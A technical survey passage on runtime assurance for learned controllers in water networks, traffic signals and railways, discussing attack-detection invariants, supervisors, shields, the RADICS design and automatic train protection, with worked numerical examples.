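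In *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System* (2016), Adepu and Mathur coded one invariant into the controller of one part of the plant. They then launched three types of stealthy attack, meant to overflow a tank or reduce output, and studied the effect of a power failure. Even this simple experiment exposed difficulties in using invariants in an operating plant. In a later security exercise, described in *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017), each PLC involved in detection ran its own checks in every control cycle. Some checks applied in every state and others only in certain states, such as when a particular valve was open.

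Engineers can derive only a limited number of rules by hand, and they make mistakes. Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with an inlet valve that should open when its tank is low, but the rule they print requires it to open when the tank is high. Their main contribution is a program that finds rules in the plant's records. It keeps the rule "if X, then Y" only when Y held every time X did during normal operation. For SWaT, it found 5,805 rules at a strict setting and 17,737 at a looser one, and checking them all took at most 0.05 seconds per reading.

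They also tested the method on the university's water-distribution testbed, WADI, which ran normally for 14 days and under 15 types of attack for two days. The neural network in the table predicts the next sensor readings and raises an alarm when the real readings differ too much from its predictions. The false-alarm column gives the published rates as seconds of false alarm in a normal day.

| Detector on WADI | Attacked seconds flagged | False alarms, seconds a day | Attack types counted as detected |
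|---|---|---|---|
| 22 rules from engineers | 46% | 518 | 14 of 15 |
| 3,259 mined rules | 41% | 17 | 14 of 15 |
| 45,847 mined rules | 47% | 181 | 15 of 15 |
| Neural network, strict setting | 12% | 26 | 2 of 15 |
| Neural network, looser setting | 43% | 104 | 8 of 15 |

The fall in false alarms from 518 seconds a day to 17 is the most useful result, since operators soon ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. The last column is generous because Feng and colleagues count an attack type as detected if the detector flags a larger share of seconds during those attacks than during normal operation. With 3,259 rules, one flagged second in an hour-long attack would be enough. Their measures also don't include how soon the first alarm came, which determines whether a governor could still have prevented an overflow.

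Another weakness of mined rules for runtime assurance is that they describe the old controller's habits as well as the laws of physics. If the old controller never ran two pumps together, the program may record that as a rule, and a new learned controller that safely runs both at once would set off alarms. The utility would have to mine the rules again after each change of controller, whereas mass balance would still apply.

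### From an alarm to a safe action

*Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports two attacks that its classifiers detected on SWaT itself. In one, a manual command opened the inlet valve of the raw-water tank. Detection alone does not stop a tank from overflowing, and the paper suggests also blocking any such command when the level gauge reads high. This would turn the detector into a governor, but only if the gauge is right. If the gauge wrongly reads high, the block keeps the valve shut while the tank drains.

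The right response depends on which measurement is false, and a failed mass balance doesn't show which one it is. For a drinking-water tank, one reasonable holding action is to set the inflow equal to the outflow, so that the level stays roughly constant until someone looks into the tank. This relies on the flow meters, so it needs the float switches as a backup. A treatment works can shut down if the tanks downstream are full enough. If they hold six hours of water, staff have up to six hours to find the fault, less the fire reserve and restart time.

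An engineer can specify what to do when the inlet is open and the tank is full, but the right response is much less clear when one of thousands of mined rules fails.

### A learned pump scheduler

In *Neuro-Symbolic Pump Scheduling for Safe and Cost-efficient Water Distribution Networks*, Islam, Yao and colleagues put a learned pump scheduler under a supervisor that follows written rules. They simulated one week of D-Town, a standard test network that resembles a small city's water supply and has 400 junctions, 11 pumps and 7 tanks. The scheduler could switch each of five groups of pumps on or off once an hour, and the supervisor could override it.

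The supervisor first corrects any tank level below 20 or above 80 per cent of its normalised range. If all levels are within these limits, it checks for a trend that would soon take a tank outside them, and then for high demand that requires more pumping. When no rule applies, it accepts the learned controller's command. The paper calls this the fallback, which is the reverse of the term's usual meaning in runtime assurance.

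| Share of hours in the safe range | Learned controller alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 | 84% | 97% |
| Tank 3 | 64% | 94% |
| Tank 4 | 61% | 62% |
| Tank 5 | 80% | 92% |
| Tank 6 | 98% | 83% |
| Tank 7 | 69% | 81% |
| All six | 76% | 85% |

Tank 2 is omitted because the pumps under the controller do not affect it. With the supervisor, the tanks were still outside the safe range for about 153 of 1,008 tank-hours, down from 242. Tank 6 got worse because it shares pumps with Tank 7, and the supervisor's rules for those pumps use only Tank 7's level. Including Tank 6's level in the rules might have prevented this conflict between two tanks under the same supervisor.

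The average cost rose from 0.168 to 0.218 on the paper's normalised scale, which is not proportional to money. Islam and colleagues call the increase modest, though it is 30 per cent. They do not report how often the supervisor intervened, or how ordinary tank-level rules would have performed without the learned controller. *Gym4ReaL* did compare its learned controller with such rules, using the same hydraulic simulator, EPANET. The D-Town results are preliminary, and the supervisor does not yet provide a guarantee like that of a recoverable-state test.

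### Learned and "intelligent" control in the field

The clearest field result concerns wastewater. Welsh Water will install hundreds of intelligent pumping systems after an earlier deployment cut energy use by 40 per cent, according to Water Industry Journal's *Welsh Water scales up intelligent pump deployment*. The account comes from Xylem, which supplies the pumps. The result is weak evidence about learned control, because "intelligent" can describe a pump that adjusts its own speed by fixed rules. The result also covers only energy use, so to judge safety, another utility would need to know what the pumps are allowed to change on their own, what takes over when they fail, how often that backup has taken over, and whether any wells overflowed.

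Other suppliers describe cautious ways to introduce learning. Autodesk Research's *Revolutionizing Water Management* proposes introducing learned setpoints gradually alongside the existing routine, because the simulator used for training may be wrong. RLTune, launched in 2026, adjusts chemical dosing, pumping and sewage aeration. Operators keep manual control, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. RLTune learns continuously, so approval of one version is limited evidence about the next.

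A fixed governor for dosing could be simple, provided its limit on the pump rate changes with the flow. Suppose the permitted chlorine dose is 0.5 to 2 milligrams a litre. At 50 litres a second, the dosing pump may deliver 25 to 100 milligrams a second. If the flow drops to 10 litres a second and the pump stays at 100 milligrams a second, the dose becomes 10 milligrams a litre. Manual control would help only if an operator noticed the overdose before that water left the works.

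### Simulating a schedule before release

Tank levels change slowly, so a utility has time to simulate a whole day's pump schedule before releasing it. The simulator starts from the measured levels, the valve positions and a demand forecast. It applies the proposed schedule step by step and calculates flows, pressures and new levels. The governor releases the schedule only if the simulation stays within every limit throughout, and otherwise keeps the utility's standard schedule. It should also reject a schedule if the simulator fails to find a solution.

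Suppose the water in the 100-square-metre tank is 3 metres deep, the bottom metre is reserved for firefighting, and the schedule keeps the pump off for five hours until electricity gets cheaper. At the forecast demand of 30 cubic metres an hour, the level falls by 0.3 metres an hour, leaving 1.5 metres after five hours, so the schedule passes. If customers draw 45 cubic metres an hour on a hot evening, the level would fall to 0.75 metres, which is below the fire reserve.

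Repeating the simulation every hour is of limited help if the forecast stays the same. After three hours the level is 1.65 metres, and the simulator still predicts 1.05 metres at the end. It rejects the schedule only after four hours, when the level is 1.20 metres. If the simulator instead assumes that the demand measured in the first hour will continue, it rejects the schedule after one hour, at 2.55 metres.

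A utility can also plan for a range of demand from the start. *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) describes a method that looks for the cheapest pumping policy that keeps tank levels and pump flows within limits under every disturbance in an assumed set. The policy includes planned flows and rules for adjusting them as disturbances occur, so the pumps need not follow a fixed timetable prepared for the worst case. The invented schedule has no such rules, but it is safe for any demand up to 40 cubic metres an hour. A burst main could exceed that, in which case neither method's guarantee applies.

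Wrong valve positions are harder to allow for. If a crew leaves a valve shut after a repair but the simulator has it open, the simulated pump fills a tank that in reality receives no water. The simulator can also be wrong when it has the correct position. Janus and Ulanicki found that a large valve's measured capacity at half opening was about a third below the manufacturer's curve, probably because of wear. A simulator using that curve would predict less than half the real pressure drop at the same flow. Comparing yesterday's simulation with yesterday's measurements would expose many such errors before they affected a new schedule.

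The D-Town simulation uses hourly steps, which are short enough to track tank levels but far too long to capture pressure surges. A schedule that keeps every tank at a safe level in the simulation can still damage a pipe by starting two pumps at once, so limits on how quickly pumps and valves may change have to stay in the local controllers.

### Valves that oscillate

A pressure-reducing valve opens or closes to hold the pressure downstream at a setpoint. It is about as simple as a controller can be, and no learned controller was involved when one in the British city that Janus and Ulanicki studied caused several burst pipes and cut off customers. The setpoint was 0.65 bar. At about 5.37 one morning, while little water was flowing, the pressure began to swing between 0.25 and 1 bar. By 6.24 the valve was moving between fully shut and 80 per cent open, and the pressure was swinging between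 0 and 4 bar. The swings shrank as people woke up and used more water, and stopped at about 8.20.

The cause was the valve's gain, the change in pressure for each percentage point of movement. The calculated gain rose as the valve closed, from about 2.3 metres per percentage point at half opening to about 6 at 20 per cent. Suppose a simplified controller moves the valve by half a percentage point for each metre of error. At half opening, an error of 1 metre becomes $1 - 0.5 \times 2.3 = -0.15$ metres after one correction, so the pressure settles. At 20 per cent it becomes $1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$ metres, then 4, then −8. Engineers who tuned this controller at midday would not see the instability that occurs before dawn.

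The proposed remedy is to make smaller corrections when the gain is higher. At 20 per cent opening, the controller would multiply each correction by 2.3/6, which brings the factor back to −0.15. This removed the large swings in a simulation that reproduced the incident, but the correction matched the simulated network perfectly, which it would not do on a real network. If a valve's controller cannot be changed, Janus and Ulanicki suggest keeping the valve between 30 and 70 per cent open.

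Two valves can also disturb each other. In a housing development in Fremont, engineers installed two sets of valves in series to reduce the pressure from about 17 bar to 8 for one zone and then to just over 3 for another. When the downstream valve closes a little, the pressure between the sets rises and the upstream valve responds, which changes the pressure at the downstream valve again. The valves began to hunt as soon as the system started, and no combination of settings stopped them. *Double or Nothing* (Water & Wastes Digest, 2005), an account from the manufacturer Bermad, reports that a new hydraulic control loop and a second control chamber in each main valve solved the problem.

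Districts with several inlets carry a similar risk. Utilities often raise a valve's pressure setpoint as the flow through it increases, to make up for pressure lost in the pipes. In a district with two inlets, raising the setpoint at one draws flow away from the other. The second inlet's setpoint then falls, and the difference grows. *Pressure Control in District Metering Areas* warns that hunting (repeated oscillation of the valves) can rule out this method in such districts, and gives setpoints based on the time of day as an alternative.

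Engineers can look for these interactions before they install anything. In *PRVs working in parallel configurations*, Ulanicki, Beaujean and colleagues (2024) simulated two identical valves side by side for the Belgian utility SWDE. Its new station has to handle 40 to 1,500 cubic metres an hour and work with a flow controller downstream. Such a study needs a model of how the valves move. In an ordinary network simulator, valves in series may appear to oscillate between time steps or prevent the calculation from converging (Innovyze, *UPC to improve PRV stability*), but this does not prove that the real valves would oscillate.

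A learned controller that lowers pressure at night to reduce leakage would push valves towards their unstable range when flow is already lowest, even if every setpoint it sent was within limits. Its governor should therefore monitor the valve's position as well as the pressure, and reject any lower setpoint that would take the opening below 30 per cent. If low demand alone closes the valve that far, the station needs a smaller valve in parallel for low flows, like the two-inch ones in Fremont.

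## Road traffic and rail

Conflicting green lights can cause a collision within seconds, so traffic engineers don't rely on the signal controller alone to prevent them. The roadside cabinet also contains a conflict monitor, a separate device that reads the voltage on the wires to the lamps and checks it against a fixed list of the movements that may be green together. If a forbidden pair stays green for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and makes the whole junction flash. According to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signals Manual*, every approach should then flash red, meaning drivers must stop before crossing.

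The usual American intersection layout has eight movements, four straight ahead and four turning left across oncoming traffic. They form 28 pairs, of which 20 conflict. Unlike with the 50 pumping stations, checking pairs is enough here, because any dangerous combination of greens includes two movements whose paths cross.

The monitor responds in the same way whatever caused the conflict. *Methods and apparatus for an improved signal monitor*, a patent, lists a malfunctioning controller, faulty switches, bad wiring and wrong supply voltages among the possible causes. A conflict caused by an unsafe command from a neural network would trigger the same response. But the monitor checks only electrical signals, so it cannot detect a signal head that has turned towards the wrong traffic. Jefferson County, Colorado, says in its online Knowledge Base that accidents or strong winds occasionally cause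 this. The monitor can also fail, and WSDOT, Washington State's transport department, has a test method for the unit in each cabinet.

Flashing red is safe but slows traffic, and in Jefferson County it lasts until a technician can fix the fault. If a bad software update made 50 junctions flash at once, and four technicians each needed 45 minutes per junction, the last junction would return to normal more than nine hours later. A governor for a learned controller should therefore reject a conflicting command before it reaches the lamps, leaving the conflict monitor to deal with faults that the governor misses.

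### Safe from collisions but stuck

The conflict monitor does not protect against gridlock. A controller can keep the main road green for an hour, while cars pile up on the side street, without ever showing the conflicting greens that the monitor is there to detect.

A queue can block the junction behind it. A 100-metre road between two junctions holds about 14 cars in each lane. If the junction at one end lets in a car every two seconds while the light at the other end is red, the lane is full after 28 seconds and the next cars stop in the junction. If this happens on all four sides of a city block, each queue is blocked by the one around the corner, and no choice of green lights will clear them.

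A single wrong command can cause a collision, so an interlock has to prevent conflicting green signals at every moment. Gridlock usually takes many commands to develop, which gives a monitor time to detect worsening traffic, but the fallback controller has to take over before queues fill the blocks.

### RADICS on four junctions

RADICS is a runtime assurance design meant for failures that develop gradually. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested it on a simulated grid of four junctions with eight roads leading in. A single neural network controlled all the signals. It had trained by reinforcement learning for about a week, on traffic of 500 vehicles an hour from each road. The fallback was a controller with a fixed cycle, timed so that each car would wait at most once at a junction.

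The governor used two monitors. One measured the average speed of all the cars on the grid. The other ran a simulation every 10 seconds to predict the average speed over the next 100 seconds, assuming that cars kept arriving as they had in the previous 10. The governor switched to the timed controller if either speed fell below 4 metres a second. It switched back when both were above 5 and at least 60 seconds had passed.

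The test began with nearly 17 minutes of ordinary traffic. Arrivals on seven of the eight roads then dropped from 500 vehicles an hour to 100 for five minutes, after which ordinary traffic returned for 20 minutes. The table gives average speeds in metres a second.

| Controller | Whole run | Ordinary traffic | Unusual traffic | Ordinary traffic again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed | 5.65 | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 |
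| Learned | 5.53 | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 |
| Learned, with the speed monitor only | 5.76 | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| RADICS, with both monitors | 5.94 | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 |

The neural network did worst when 70 per cent fewer cars arrived. Wheatman and colleagues chose this pattern because they had found that the network handled it badly, but engineers who tested only heavier traffic would have missed this weakness. The network still did worse than the timed controller for the 20 minutes after ordinary traffic returned.

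During the unusual traffic, cars were 14 per cent slower with RADICS than with the timed controller, and 42 per cent slower with the neural network alone. The switching limit accounts for part of the 14 per cent. The timed controller averaged at least 5.6 metres a second in every period, so with a limit of 4 metres a second, traffic under the neural network can be almost 30 per cent slower than that before the measured speed triggers a switch. RADICS was fastest over the whole run, but this result depends on how often unusual traffic occurs, which a single simulated run cannot show.

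Without the forecast, control alternated between the neural network and the timed controller. Each time the timed controller restored the speed, the neural network took over and failed again. The forecast prevented this by predicting that the speed would not hold, and it also triggered the first switch earlier.

Wheatman and colleagues call the forecasting part a "white-box" monitor, meaning one that looks inside the learned controller, for example to estimate the controller's confidence. The version they tested relied only on simulating traffic, so its warnings depend on the simulator's accuracy. They suggest that later versions could measure how much current traffic differs from the traffic used in training.

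The average speed can hide a local failure, as the average of the hospital's pressure readings did. If 10 of 100 cars are stuck at a light that never changes and the rest are travelling at 6 metres a second, the average is still 5.4 metres a second, above both limits. Monitoring the longest wait on each approach would detect the stuck light. Snow or an accident can also lower the average, and switching controllers may not help then.

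Wheatman and colleagues set two conditions for using RADICS. The first is that no single decision may cause a total failure, which they think probably rules out self-driving cars. Real traffic signals meet this condition only because other equipment prevents conflicting green lights. The second is that there must be an acceptable alternative controller. If nobody can prove an alternative safe, they would accept the controller already in use, since RADICS should then fail no more often than the existing system. This holds only if the old controller can restore traffic from any state in which it takes over, and a timed signal could not clear four blocked streets.

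The test used one learned controller and one governor for the whole grid. In a real city, each junction might have its own controller and governor, but Wheatman and colleagues left separate governors for future work. Tamim Sookoor, one of the designers, also worked on a follow-up, *Runtime Assurance for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dementyeva, Hickert and colleagues, 2022), but its two pages leave little room for a larger evaluation.

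### Shields for traffic lights

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, put a separate shield at each junction. Most shields block unsafe actions. This one changes a signal's command when the expected benefit to traffic outweighs a fixed cost for intervening. It tries to keep the long-run average of

$$\gamma\,\big|\max(n,s)-\max(e,w)\big| + (1-\gamma)\,c\,I$$

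as low as possible. Here $n$, $s$, $e$ and $w$ are the numbers of cars waiting to the north, south, east and west, and $I$ is 1 if the shield changes the command and 0 if it does not. The cost of a change is $c$, and $\gamma$ was 0.5 in the tests. With 2 cars waiting to the north, 3 to the south, 9 to the east and 4 to the west, the imbalance is 6.

The shield predicted queues by estimating how likely each change was, and it updated these estimates as it observed traffic. Each new observation of a situation reduced the weight of earlier ones by 70 per cent. To keep the calculation small, the model at first counted no more than three waiting cars in each direction, so it treated a queue of 20 as a queue of 3. Shields with a high penalty for intervening were slow to act until regular updates let the model count longer queues.

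In one simulation by Pranger and colleagues, a signal gave each direction 20 seconds of green in turn. After 500 seconds, one road began to carry 65 per cent of the arriving cars and long queues formed. Shields reduced total waiting time by orders of magnitude. They had a similar effect at six junctions in a model of part of Helsinki, where a blocked section of highway forced cars onto smaller roads. The Helsinki result covers all the cars in the simulation, so it includes any queues that a shield moved to the next junction. Pranger and colleagues also used shields to give buses priority, which made other traffic wait longer.

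The gains look large partly because the original controllers could not adapt. An ordinary signal with detectors in the road would also have given the busy direction more time. Pranger and colleagues did not run tests with neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, but left these to future work.

Their method is also faster than an earlier one that treated the controller as an opponent. With up to nine cars modelled in each direction, computing a shield took 0.158 seconds instead of 632. It is faster because it assumes that the controller will keep behaving as it has so far. That is reasonable for a fixed cycle, but RADICS's neural network behaved very differently once the traffic changed.

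### Learned signals on real streets

Some learned controllers already run real traffic signals. *Traffic-R1* describes a language model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on mobile chips. The model manages signals that affect more than 55,000 drivers a day, and its developers report that average queues are more than 5 per cent shorter.

In Beijing, an AI system adjusts the signals at 19 junctions in the Haidian district. It uses a large model to analyse traffic and can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. According to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), average speed rose by about 21 per cent at 13 of the junctions, and a congestion index fell by about 19 per cent. The newspaper compares the system with signals whose timing never changes, which are easy to improve on. It also reports that the system lengthens a green light by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction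 is congested. If that range is a fixed limit, it would work as a simple governor, because one bad decision could add no more than 15 seconds to a green light.

Other field trials used controllers described as AI or software agents, which may or may not involve learning. US DOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports about 30 per cent less time in traffic at one busy junction. *Deployment of a Plug-In Multi-Agent System for Traffic Signal Timing* (Torabi, Zalila-Wenkstern and colleagues, 2020) reports that delay fell by an average of 40 per cent over three weeks at three junctions in Richardson, Texas, where cooperating agents took account of feedback from every agent a change would affect.

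Comparisons of traffic before and after a new system need care, because a small change in demand can have a large effect on queues. In the simplest queueing model, a junction running at a fraction $\rho$ of its capacity holds an average of $\rho/(1-\rho)$ vehicles. At 95 per cent of capacity, the average is 19. If 5 per cent fewer cars arrive, perhaps because of a school holiday, the average falls to about 9 without any change to the signals.

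Like the figures for Welsh Water's pumps, these figures don't show how often a fallback took over. They also don't show the longest wait any driver had.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) points out that many studies simplify the signal timing and test too few traffic conditions. Its controller uses the full eight-movement layout of real signals. In simulations of one junction, it reduced average delay by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the movement, compared with a well-tuned signal that responded to detectors. That is a fairer baseline than a fixed-time signal, but results from simulation may not hold on real streets. *Sim2Signal* (2026) proposes a set of benchmarks for the move from simulation to the street.

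### How a line of safe cars amplifies braking

On an open road, a slight touch of the brakes can grow into a traffic jam even if every driver keeps a safe distance. In a simple model, each car aims for a speed equal to its gap to the car in front divided by a chosen time gap $h$, and takes time to adjust:

$$\tau\,\dot v_i = \frac{s_i}{h} - v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the speed of car $i$, $s_i$ its gap and $\tau$ its response time. A single car behind a steady leader always settles. But if $h$ is less than $2\tau$, slow swings in speed grow from each car to the next.

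Suppose a line of cars travels at 10 metres a second, each with a response time of 1 second and a normal time gap of 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. Swings in speed that last about 11 seconds grow fastest, becoming 9 per cent larger with each car. If the leader's speed swings this way by 0.5 metres a second either side of its average, the tenth follower's swings by 1.2 and the twentieth's by 2.9. The thirtieth follower's speed swings between about 3 and 17 metres a second, and its gap shrinks to about 2.5 metres. A monitor that sounds an alarm only when the gap falls below 2 metres would not sound it for any of the 30 cars.

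A time gap of 2 seconds would stop the growth, but at this speed it would cut each lane's capacity from about 2,120 cars an hour to 1,440, assuming cars 5 metres long. A more selective governor could lengthen the time gap only when the swings in its own car's speed are larger than those of the car in front. It would need no communication between cars.

A few automated cars may also be able to absorb the waves. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports experiments on a circular track. In one, people drove all 21 cars at first, and a wave appeared after 79 seconds. One car then switched to automatic control with a steady target speed, which the researchers raised in steps to 8 metres a second. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that this car damped the wave, which came back when a person took over again.

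In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated vehicles into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 in Nashville, the largest experiment of its kind at the time. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that the vehicles used various algorithms and that one was driven by the paper's own controller, which was not learned, so at most 99 had learned controllers. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) nevertheless describes all 100 as having them.

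The automated vehicles were expected to make up 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic, with 30 to 100 human drivers around each. In the simple model, a swing grows nearly fourteenfold over 30 cars, so each automated car would have to absorb a much larger wave than on the circular track. The experiment is good evidence that learned controllers can drive among people on a busy road, but it provides little evidence about a line made up mostly of learned controllers, where each would respond to the others.

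Learned controllers have also set variable speed limits on the same highway. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses 276 cameras along a 4.2-mile stretch to track individual vehicles and study how drivers respond. Their response matters because a governor that keeps the limit on each sign within a permitted range can't ensure that drivers obey it.

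### Automatic train protection

Railways can enforce their limits. Equipment along the track detects which sections are occupied, and the signalling system permits each train to travel only as far as a certain point. Automatic train protection, a computer on board, calculates whether the train can still stop before that point. If $d$ is the remaining distance, $v$ the speed, $t$ the time the brakes take to respond and $b$ the braking rate the train can be sure of, the condition is

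$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} \leq d.$$

A train travelling at 20 metres a second, with brakes that take 2 seconds to respond and then slow it by 0.8 metres a second every second, needs 290 metres to stop. If it gets closer than that to the point where it must stop without having slowed down, the computer applies the brakes. The calculation is the same whether the driving commands come from a person, a conventional program or a neural network. It tests whether the train is in a recoverable state, with braking as the fallback.

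Road signals have no such power over a car. The conflict monitor ensures that the lamps don't contradict each other, but a driver can still go through a red light. The Florida Department of Transportation plans for junctions that send signal information to vehicles. In its *conflict monitor status* message, roadside equipment reports any difference between that information and the lamps, so that it can enter a fail-safe mode. This protects vehicles from false information, but the driver or the car's own software still decides whether to stop.

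Enforcement is easier on railways than on roads. A train cannot leave its track, and the railway can refuse entry to trains without the right equipment. Track equipment can detect a train even if its radio has failed. Roads carry old cars, bicycles and pedestrians, most of which have no equipment to report their position or stop them.

Cars also travel too close together to follow the railway's rule of keeping a full stopping distance. At 30 metres per second, a car that responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If every car kept that distance, a lane would carry about 860 cars an hour, roughly half as many as with a two-second gap. Such spacing is practical on a railway because one train may carry hundreds of people.

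Automatic train protection still leaves some risks. Wet leaves on the rails can lengthen the stopping distance, and the system may not detect a car stuck on a level crossing. The system also doesn't prevent gridlock. Suppose a single-track line has a passing place with two tracks, and a dispatcher sends an eastbound train into each while a westbound train approaches on the single track. All three trains stop safely, but none can go forward, and one has to reverse before the others can move. A learned dispatcher would therefore need its own governor, which releases a train only if some sequence of moves can still get every train to its destination.
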